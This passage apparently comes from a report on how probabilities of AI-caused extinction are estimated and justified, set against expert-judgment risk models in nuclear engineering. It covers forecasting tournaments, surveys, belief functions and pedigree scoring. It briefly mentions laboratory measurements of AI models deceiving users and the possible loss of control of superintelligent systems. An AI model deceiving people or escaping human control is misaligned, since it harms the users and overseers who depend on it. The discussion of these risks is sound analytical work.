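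They also largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that it is fine in principle to give probabilities to unique events. They object that existing AI forecasts are unreliable and lack justification. In theory that could change, though they don't expect it to. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions. They welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on the labour market, because forecasters can build up a relevant track record on such questions.

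This is all consistent with the view that every probability is a degree of belief. Like Flage and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor care about the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. They cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's three criteria for confidence in a forecast, and think AI extinction estimates do badly on two of them: a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

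### The 2022 tournament

Their best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. The others were "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually accurate at forecasting events up to about two years ahead.

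*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters and could revise them. Later stages brought the two groups together. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts and for writing persuasive arguments, knowing that this was a substitute. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

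These were the estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

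Four months of argument hardly narrowed the disagreement between the two groups. Kaplan's principle that the same evidence must lead to the same probability implies that they should have moved closer as they shared what they knew. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, agree that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians, but find it less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with little risk of being embarrassed by events. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried other people were.

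Narayanan and Kapoor also read the written arguments and found no quantitative models of how likely a bad outcome would be once powerful AI existed. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally kill everyone. They did not object to such speculation, but saw no reason it should make a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

People who share the same evidence can disagree about how to weigh it, so a wide spread of estimates doesn't prove that there is no evidence. Even a low estimate can be worrying. A probability of 0.38 percent between 2022 and 2100, spread evenly, is about one in 20,000 a year. Core damage in the imaginary two-pump plant has the same frequency, but the worst outcome there is much smaller than the end of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose,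 but they suspect that even 0.38 percent is far too high.

They have some grounds for suspecting this. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange-sounding arguments.

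The wording of the question may also matter a great deal. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave a median estimate of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by wording than the public. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could overturn the tournament's medians.

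Forecasters may also be biased toward underestimating the risk. Superforecasters earned their reputations on short-range questions, where predicting little change is often right. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. Where the burden of proof lies is a political question, and the answer doesn't affect whether 0.38 percent is too high or too low.

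### Estimates since 2022

The tournament recorded what people believed in 2022. Participants made their last revisions on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a median of 5 percent for extinction or something similar on most versions of the question, and 10 percent on one. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower. Much of the disagreement came from general worldviews that had little to do with AI.

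In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one where AI in 2030 is still no more than a capable assistant and one where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

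| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is a better way to ask because everyone will be able to see by 2030 which world is closer to the real one, so at least that part of the disagreement will end. The figures within each row are still expert judgments.

These surveys asked different people about different outcomes, so differences between their estimates may not show a trend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel of 272 experts who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This panel's "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The much lower estimates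 in the table, 0.08 to 1 percent, are for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

Some people's estimates also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people at a Harvard event in March 2026 gave a median probability of 50 percent beforehand, and 70 percent afterward, that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The event was about a book that predicts this outcome. Among newcomers to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while a fifth of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The respondents were self-selected, and newcomers might reasonably learn a lot in an evening. Still, an engineer who had estimated a pump's failure rate from 10,000 recorded starts would not change it by 20 percentage points after a single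 talk.

By September 2026 these numbers had reached a much larger audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said publicly that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as a safety warning, like one from Boeing's head of safety about the next generation of aircraft. A companion article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), stated that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

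### Can the world correct the number?

Researchers call an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe a "p(doom)". *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, compares p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If Graunt had doubled his figure, the parish records would have shown the error. Similarly, hospital data would soon have refuted an epidemiologist who put the fatality rate of COVID at 10 percent in early 2020. But someone whose p(doom) is 5 percent can think of another route to catastrophe and raise it to 7.5 percent, and no observation will show that the new figure is wrong.

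The author also says that subjective probabilities are unfalsifiable by nature, but that objection would apply to weather forecasts and reactor risk estimates too. If it rains after a forecaster gave rain a 30 percent chance, the forecaster wasn't necessarily wrong, and one damaged reactor core wouldn't refute an estimated frequency of 0.00005 a year. The author partly recognises this and says that one checks a forecaster's record over hundreds of predictions instead. The remaining objection is that no comparable set of predictions exists for AI extinction, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records.

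The philosopher Alan Hájek's argument about reference classes has a similar limitation when someone uses it against AI estimates alone. Hájek held that anyone who gives a probability to a single event must first decide what kind of event it is, whatever they think probability means. The essay applies this to extinction caused by AI, which could count as a new technology going wrong or as the loss of a species. But the argument applies equally to whether a pump will start tomorrow. The difference is that later pump failures will show if the class was badly chosen.

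The author more specifically criticizes the step from what the author calls proximate estimates to ultimate ones. Researchers can measure how often an AI model deceives its users in a laboratory, or how often a safety technique fails, but nobody has a tested model that leads from laboratory deception to extinction. For COVID, epidemiologists had models that connected proximate measurements with deaths, and they could test those models. The author therefore wants researchers to concentrate on claims that experiments can refute, and wants institutions to fund a range of approaches, start with cheap and reversible measures and set thresholds for observable harm. The author points out that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one.

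That is sensible advice, but a government deciding how much to spend preparing for pandemics, like Lindley's chemical engineer, still acts on some view of how likely they are.

Forecasters who defend extinction estimates argue that words such as "unlikely" and "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer ones that people interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they have a rough number in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a threshold near 0.015 percent.

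Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose contradictions. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a probability of one in a million and gives 1 percent to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, but says such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the probability of the attack followed by extinction would be 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their total for extinction. Nobody could have found the mistake if they had only said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

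The defenders also value forecasts that change as evidence comes in. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, when some commentators still argued that it wouldn't. The invasion began on February 24. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the tournament might give different numbers if repeated, but the defenders think it should be repeated for that reason.

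The Ukraine example is a good argument for forecasting wars, because forecasters could follow troop movements week by week and everyone knew the answer within months. For AI, the hope is that people who predict the next few years well will also have the better view of the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-range tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Karger and colleagues had already found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so short-run results may never help much in judging who is right.

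The defence therefore shows that a stated probability is more useful than a vague word, at least for people trying to find out where they disagree, but it does little to show that a government should rely on that probability.

### Explaining a rule to the people who pay for it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials who restrict what people may do because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to them, whereas anyone may publish odds on the Kentucky Derby without giving reasons. Officials can only get that explanation from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The ban would harm companies and users who benefit from open models,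 and officials would have to justify it with a speculative future risk.

One objection is that regulators already use probabilities based on expert judgment. The NRC, for instance, convened a panel to estimate how often large reactor pipes break when it was considering changes to its emergency cooling rules. If that is legitimate, relying on expert judgment can't in itself disqualify an estimate. The deciding factor may be that the regulator follows a documented procedure, so a plant owner who dislikes the answer can see who was on the panel, what evidence they had and how their opinions were combined.

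Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with this kind of documentation, giving a clear account of its process and evidence, and they think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report an average. They praise the 2022 tournament, whose report runs to more than 750 pages, for its transparency. They still reject its numbers, largely because they could read the arguments and found them weak. Documentation therefore answers the complaint that a probability is arbitrary or secret, but it can't improve the reasons behind the probability. A pipe expert can refer to inspection records and the physics of cracks, which the plant owner can dispute item by item, while the owner of an AI company who read the tournament report would mostly find other people's speculation.

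This is a strong argument against basing a costly rule on a particular figure, but a weaker one against the rule itself, because it assumes that the rule's supporters have the burden of proof. An American company that wants to run a reactor must show the NRC that the plant is safe enough; nobody has to prove first that it is dangerous. If AI developers had the same burden, the lack of any justified probability would count against them. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, as most democracies do for publishing and software. People who think building a superintelligent AI is more like operating a reactor will put it on the developers, and a better probability estimate wouldn't settle that disagreement.

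Several readers of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carries the essay, objected that uncertainty affects the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. One reader asked what officials should do if a large share of national security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons the following year at around 5 percent. That estimate would also lack a good reference class, but ignoring it would be odd. Officials would probably question the experts closely and take precautions that didn't depend on the exact figure.

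Another reader raised a problem that affects low estimates as much as high ones. People can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody deflects them, then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline because it depends throughout on what people do. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, so they doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. If a government cited their low estimates as a reason not to make rules, it would remove one of the reasons the estimates were low.

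Narayanan and Kapoor have since put less weight on the probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. The Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, says that they still contrast AI risk probabilities with the actuarial data behind insurance prices, and that they want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

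They returned to the question of legitimacy in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They wrote that an intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be the ones doing the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. This standard is more flexible than the 2024 principle about beliefs that reasonable people can reject, because it allows precaution when the case for it is good enough. The question was becoming practical by June 12, 2026, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

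Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. They would fund security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. Officials can defend these measures without choosing a number, because the measures make sense whether the chance of extinction is 0.38 percent or 12 percent. But they mainly protect against people who misuse AI. They would do much less about loss of control of a superintelligent system, which Narayanan and Kapoor had named in 2024 as a central source of uncertainty. A government deciding whether to slow the development of such systems would still have to judge how likely loss of control is.

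## The view that reliance on judgment comes in degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI extinction differs from a car accident only in how little it resembles past events. If reliance on judgment is a matter of degree, we should be able to say how much a particular estimate relies on it, but the probability alone doesn't show that. Several risk analysts have tried to work out what else should be reported. They agree with Apostolakis and Winkler that a probability expresses somebody's knowledge, but they think decision-makers need more than the probability.

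### The knowledge behind the number

Flage and colleagues, who write a probability as P(*A* given *K*), want analysts to describe the background knowledge *K* as well as state the number. Much of *K* consists of assumptions, and an analyst who knows little about a system has to make stronger ones than an analyst who knows it well. In *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, Aven and Zio (2010) mention an analyst who estimates the probability of deaths on an offshore installation by assuming that the structure will withstand a certain load. If the structure fails at a lower load, the estimate was misleading, and nobody could have seen that from the number alone.

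The analyst could instead assign a probability to the structure holding and average over both possibilities. This is worth doing, but it can't remove *K*. The new probability also depends on data and the current understanding of the physics, and nobody can average over everything they take for granted.

*K* matters because the analyst is rarely the person who decides. A minister who chooses between safety measures using a consultant's report gets a probability but lacks the consultant's background knowledge. A probability of 0.3 might justify acting at once if it rests on good data, or paying for a study first if it rests on hardly any.

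Flage and colleagues classify assessments in a grid. Its three rows are strong knowledge (which needs only weak assumptions), medium knowledge, and poor knowledge (which needs strong assumptions). The three columns show who shares the assessment: only the analysts who made it, experts in general, or a much wider group. The failure rate of a pump with 10,000 recorded starts belongs where knowledge is strong and agreement is wide. One engineer's guess about molten fuel belongs where knowledge is poor and only the analyst holds the view. Flage and colleagues don't rank the cells, because a decision-maker may sometimes want that engineer's personal opinion. Agreement can also be wide where knowledge is poor, since a whole profession may share an untested assumption.

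To place an analysis in a row, they use a rough test. Knowledge is weak if any one of these conditions holds:

- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data are missing or unreliable
- experts disagree
- nobody understands the phenomena well, or the models predict them poorly

Knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the models predict accurately. Anything between weak and strong is medium. The analyst then checks how much each doubtful assumption affects the result. Suppose a study of a process plant assumes that leaking gas will ignite immediately. The analyst can recalculate the expected number of deaths with a delay of 30 seconds. If the number hardly changes, the weak support for the assumption doesn't matter much.

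*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same practice for people who evaluate AI models, and warns them not to treat the strength of knowledge as a measure of the assessment's quality. Careful, honest analysts who study something poorly understood will report weak knowledge.

### Why Lindley thought one number was enough

Dennis Lindley, the statistician who told the story of the chemical engineer, didn't want anything added to the probability. In *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), he argued that people measure uncertainties so that they can combine them, and that only probability combines them properly. He pointed out that adverbs, which one politician preferred to numbers, are hard to combine. His standard of measurement was an urn of red and white balls, which works like Kaplan and Garrick's basket of coupons. These probabilities add and multiply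 correctly because proportions of balls do. He rejected fuzzy logic and possibility theory, which combine uncertainties by taking the largest or smallest of them.

Nobody can say exactly what proportion of red balls would match the chance of a nuclear explosion within 50 miles next year. Lindley replied that people can believe there is a distance to the moon without knowing how to measure it. *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly* (O'Hagan and Oakley, 2004) takes the same position. It attributes the imprecision to what experts say about their uncertainty, so the remedy is to question them better. Aven and Zio report a similar argument by the statisticians Bernardo and Smith, that a scientist whose instrument can only place a reading between 3.126 and 3.135 writes down 3.13 and carries on.

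The comparison with the moon assumes that a definite degree of belief exists and is just hard to measure. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied this. He accused Bayesians of confusing the difficulty of measuring a definite probability with the claim that someone's probability ought to be indefinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks how likely it is that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might answer 0.75 but struggle to explain why they didn't choose 0.75001, and thinking harder about their own beliefs probably wouldn't help.

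The encyclopedia also describes a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single probability for blue fits both choices. The choices make sense if the person's probability for blue is the whole range from 0 to 2/3 and the person prefers bets with known odds. But the puzzle isn't decisive, because the choices also make sense if the person suspects that whoever is offering the bet has rigged the urn.

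Lindley's position is strongest for events that have a frequency, because Kaplan and Garrick's curve over the possible frequencies can then show how much more the analyst knows about one event than about another with the same probability. The position is weaker for events that happen only once. Aven and Zio think it makes no sense to define a frequency for a terrorist attack, and the curve can't be drawn without one. A Bayesian could still list how far each possible discovery would move the probability, but each entry would be another judgment. A minister would learn more from a sentence about how good the data are.

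The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Even when knowledge is poor and has no clear structure, Flage and colleagues recommend that analysts give an exact probability, as Lindley wanted, and describe that knowledge (*K*) next to it.

### Giving a range

In betting terms, the lower end of an interval probability is the highest price at which you would be sure to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the lowest price at which you would be sure to sell it. At prices in between, you may do neither. An interval from 0.2 to 0.5 means you think the event is more likely than drawing one particular ball from five, and less likely than drawing one particular ball from two.

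An analyst who wants to avoid making an assumption can give a range instead of a single number. In the two-pump plant, the core damage frequency of 0.00005 a year depends on the pumps failing independently. If the analyst knows only that the main pump fails 10 percent of the time and the backup 5 percent, the frequency could be anything from 0, if the two never fail together, to 0.0005 a year, if the backup fails only when the main pump does. This range is correct however the failures are related, but it won't help a regulator who wants to know whether the frequency is below 0.0001. The analyst can raise the lower end to 0.00005 by assuming that a failure of one pump never makes a failure of the other less likely. That assumption is weaker than independence, but somebody still has to judge that it is true.

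Aven and Zio report a more realistic case, a fault tree for a backup system that shuts down a boiling water reactor. The analysts had enough information about some components to assign probability distributions to their failure rates. For the others, they used a weaker description based on a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. When they used ordinary probabilities for every component, the system's chance of failing when needed averaged 0.0179. When they kept the weaker descriptions, they could say only that the probability of this chance being 0.01 or less was between 0.214 and 0.608. Aven and Zio concede that a decision-maker might then ask the analysts, as the experts, where in that range they would put it. Aven and Zio want analysts to report ranges alongside their own probabilities, so that readers can see how much the assumptions contribute.

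*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reviewed the field, starting from about 370 publications. It found that ordinary probability still predominates and that many fields make little practical use of the alternatives, although some of these represent a lack of knowledge better.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026) recommends one of these alternatives for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This alternative comes from a theory of evidence that the statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, belief in a claim measures the strength of the evidence for it, and the claim's plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

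Lohn explains the two measures with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the question is how strongly you should expect a star on the next roll.

- Belief is 1/6, because you know of only one face with a star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because only the two blank faces rule a star out.
- The difference, 3/6, is ignorance, and corresponds to the three faces you haven't seen.

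If asked for the probability of a star, you might say 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have one. That assumes the unseen faces are similar to the seen ones. Someone who started by considering every number of stars from zero to six equally likely would say about 0.37. You would still agree that the probability is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6.

Belief in a claim and belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 1. If a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses a colonel of murder, belief in the colonel's guilt is 0.8 and belief in his innocence is 0. The remaining 0.2 is the chance that the testimony is worthless, and worthless testimony isn't evidence that he is innocent.

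Lohn represents an expert's position on AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For rolling a star on the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, which is 1/3 in this case.

Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration in which forecasters concerned about AI and sceptics failed to agree, using probabilities of 25 percent and 0.1 percent for the two groups. It is mathematically possible that both groups had exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

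| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this example, neither group has much evidence that a catastrophe will happen. The sceptics think they have good evidence that it won't, while the concerned group thinks hardly anyone knows anything. Lohn doesn't claim that the forecasters meant this, and infers from their arguments that their beliefs in catastrophe probably differed too. But nobody asked them, and their probabilities alone don't show what they meant. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Asking takes very little effort, and the answers would be useful even to someone who never did the calculations.

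### Whether ranges remove judgment or move it

Anyone can get 1/6 and 4/6 for the die by counting, because everyone knows that it has six faces and which three they have seen. The range from 0 to 0.0005 for the two-pump plant follows from the pumps' records. Ranges like these remove a judgment, although they may be too wide to use. For AI catastrophe there is nothing like the die's faces to count, so an expert has to put numbers on both the certainty and the ignorance. Lohn admits that this is as hard as supplying a probability, and that experts have had less practice at it.

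Flage and colleagues make the same complaint about intervals in general. An expert who finds an estimate of 0.3 arbitrary will probably find the bounds 0.2 and 0.5 arbitrary too, which they call a "double source of arbitrariness". People may not even distinguish between different kinds of upper limit. In a small experiment described in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95 percent confident of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The average was about 90 minutes in both groups.

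Combining experts' judgments requires more choices. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 percent are ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen, how far to trust the experts, and whether they had separate evidence. When the experts contradict each other, the analyst must also choose a rule for combining their estimates. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance.

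| The analyst's choices | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance, separate evidence | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, separate evidence, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The same, with Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable, separate evidence, Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, but both experts read the same articles, so the analyst averages their views | 0.052 | 0.75 |

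The last row uses geometric averaging, a method called logarithmic pooling. The experts say the same thing in every row, but the resulting belief in a catastrophe varies by a factor of ten. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. The experts' judgment is still an input, and the analyst has added several judgments in constructing the model.

Kutej and Rass treat ignorance as a separate category from ordinary lack of knowledge. Ignorance means that nobody can meaningfully specify a probability distribution or a plausible range. For such a risk, the only probability range that requires no judgment is 0 to 1.

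### Grading where a number came from

An older approach leaves the number alone and grades how people arrived at it. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz published a scheme of this kind in 1990 called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. A guide by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains the parts. The numeral and unit are the estimate itself, and the spread is its margin of error. The assessment is a verdict on its reliability, such as "optimistic". The pedigree is a set of scores from 0 to 4 for the way people produced the number. These are the criteria for data on emissions:

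| Criterion | Score of 4 | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Exact measure of the quantity wanted | Measure of something else that correlates well | No clear relation |
| Empirical basis | Controlled experiments, large direct samples | Modelled or indirect data | Crude speculation |
| Method | Best practice in an established discipline | Acceptable, but limited consensus on reliability | No discernible rigour |
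| Validation | Long comparison with independent measurements | Comparison with measurements that aren't independent | None |

Other kinds of information need other criteria, but these criteria show how the scheme would work on a reactor study. A pump failure rate from industry records might score 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 13 out of 16. An engineer's estimate of how molten fuel behaves might score 2, 1, 2 and 0, for a total of 5.

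Experts assign these scores, so the scheme itself relies on judgment, but PBL at least shows where they disagree. In one case, six experts scored an assumption about gas depletion in an energy model. The resulting diagram has one axis for each criterion. A green area extends to the lowest score anyone gave, an amber band continues to the highest, and the rest is red. A wide amber band means that the experts disagreed about how good the assumption was, which an average would have hidden.

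A low pedigree score is a concern when the input also has a large effect on the uncertainty of the result, so PBL recommends plotting one against the other. An input with a poor pedigree and little effect can stay as it is. If an input has a large effect but a good pedigree, its uncertainty may reflect real variation in the world, such as the weather. Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, applied NUSAP in four case studies and found that it worked for complex models as well as simple calculations, and for assumptions as well as numbers.

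### Five questions to ask of any risk model

Pedigree scores suit single numbers, while Flage and colleagues' grid is better for a whole analysis. The five questions below draw on both, but the list is original to this report.

1. Which inputs come from measurement? An analyst can produce records for some numbers and only an expert's word for others. The proportion matters less than whether the result depends heavily on the numbers without records.
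2. What supports the structure? The structure includes the list of scenarios, the steps that connect them and assumptions such as independence. Its support may be well-tested physics, experience with similar systems, or only the fact that it sounds reasonable.
3. How far do qualified analysts differ? If competent people who study the same problem arrive at answers 100 times apart, at least some of them are far off. If they agree, they may still share a mistake.
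4. Would obtainable data change the answer? Somebody must be able to collect the data at a reasonable cost and in time for the decision, and the estimate must respond to them.
5. Can anyone check the result? This means comparing the final probabilities with what happens, which is different from checking the inputs.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the two-pump plant, every input could come from long records while the assumption that the pumps fail independently had no support. Even with a well-supported structure, nobody could check a frequency of one damaged core in 20,000 years by watching the plant. A weather forecaster who looks at the sky and gives rain a 30 percent chance gets that number straight from judgment, but can compare hundreds of such numbers with the weather within a few years. Lindley mentions that people have trained weather forecasters by scoring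 them in this way.

The other questions are just as independent of each other. A newly designed pump that has never been run has no measured failure rate, but a few weeks of tests would provide one. A model that includes the pump therefore does badly on the first question and well on the fourth. Engineers who all learned from the same textbook may give nearly identical answers about molten fuel, even without any measurements.

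Placing all risk models on a single scale from data to judgment is therefore misleading. If marks for the five questions were added up, a model with perfect records and an untested structure could get the same total as one that was mediocre throughout, even though the two would need different improvements. How much weight each question should get also depends on the user. An insurer who covers thousands of similar cases can rely on checking results, whereas a regulator who has to license a single plant before it opens will care more about what supports the model's structure.

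## How much expert judgment nuclear and chemical risk models contain

The once-a-century break rate for the cooling pipe in the two-pump plant was made up for the example. An analyst modelling a real reactor needs an actual estimate, but for the largest pipes there are no breaks to count, so in the early 2000s the NRC asked twelve experts to estimate the rate.

### Why nobody could look up the answer

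American rules require a reactor's emergency cooling system to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying its cooling water. In most pressurised water reactors, that pipe is about 30 inches across. Engineers widely consider such a break extremely unlikely, and preparing for it takes resources that might do more for safety elsewhere. The NRC therefore considered basing the requirement on a smaller break. To choose a size, it had to know how much rarer larger breaks are.

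The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes two ways analysts had to estimate how often these accidents happen, neither of which was good enough. One was to use operating records. When the Reactor Safety Study came out in 1975, the industry had accumulated fewer than 200 years of reactor operation, so the analysts borrowed failure data from oil and gas pipelines and scaled them to the length of pipe in a nuclear plant. They knew that pipelines get less careful inspection than nuclear plant pipes and that construction equipment sometimes hits them.

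A 1999 study for the NRC used nuclear data instead. For medium and large breaks, its analysts multiplied the number of leaks by the chance that a leaking pipe would break, which they took to be 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres, or 2.5 percent for a 100-millimetre pipe. But the formula came from work on metal fatigue, and some pipes break without leaking first. Hydrogen exploded inside pipes at the Hamaoka plant in Japan and the Brunsbüttel plant in Germany. At the Surry plant in 1986, an 18-inch pipe elbow burst after flowing water had worn it thin.

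Past records can also be a poor guide to the future. For about four years in the early 1980s, American plants with boiling water reactors found stress corrosion cracks roughly ten times as often as before. These cracks form when a pipe is under strain in hot water. Then the remedies took effect, and the rate fell below its level before 1980. A forecast based on the years before the surge would have been far too optimistic, while one based on the middle of it would have been far too pessimistic. By the time of the NRC's study, a similar kind of cracking had appeared in pressurised water reactors, and nobody knew how soon plants would get it under control.

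The other method was to calculate how cracks start, grow and break a pipe. Engineers can do this for pipes that have never broken, but the answer depends heavily on their assumptions. In one comparison, moving a crack from tough stainless steel to the weaker metal of a weld changed the chance of the pipe breaking by a factor of up to 100,000. Either location could be realistic, depending on the joint. Calculations from the 1980s for one manufacturer's reactors put the median frequency of a complete break caused by crack growth at less than once in a trillion years.

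### Twelve people and five base cases

The NRC rehearsed the exercise with its own staff, then listed 55 candidates, approached 25 and chose 12 experts. They came from reactor makers, a plant owner, laboratories, consultancies and European regulators, and all had at least 25 years of relevant experience.

At their first meeting, the panelists practised on questions outside their field, such as how many American men aged 65 or over the 2000 census had counted. For each question they gave a middle value, which they judged the answer equally likely to be above or below, and a lower and an upper bound, each with a 5 percent chance that the answer lay beyond it. The ranges between the bounds should have contained the right answer 90 percent of the time, but did so only 61 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the question. On questions about chronic disease, the panelists estimated ratios between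 age groups better than the rates themselves, which fitted the organisers' plan to ask about pipes mostly in ratios.

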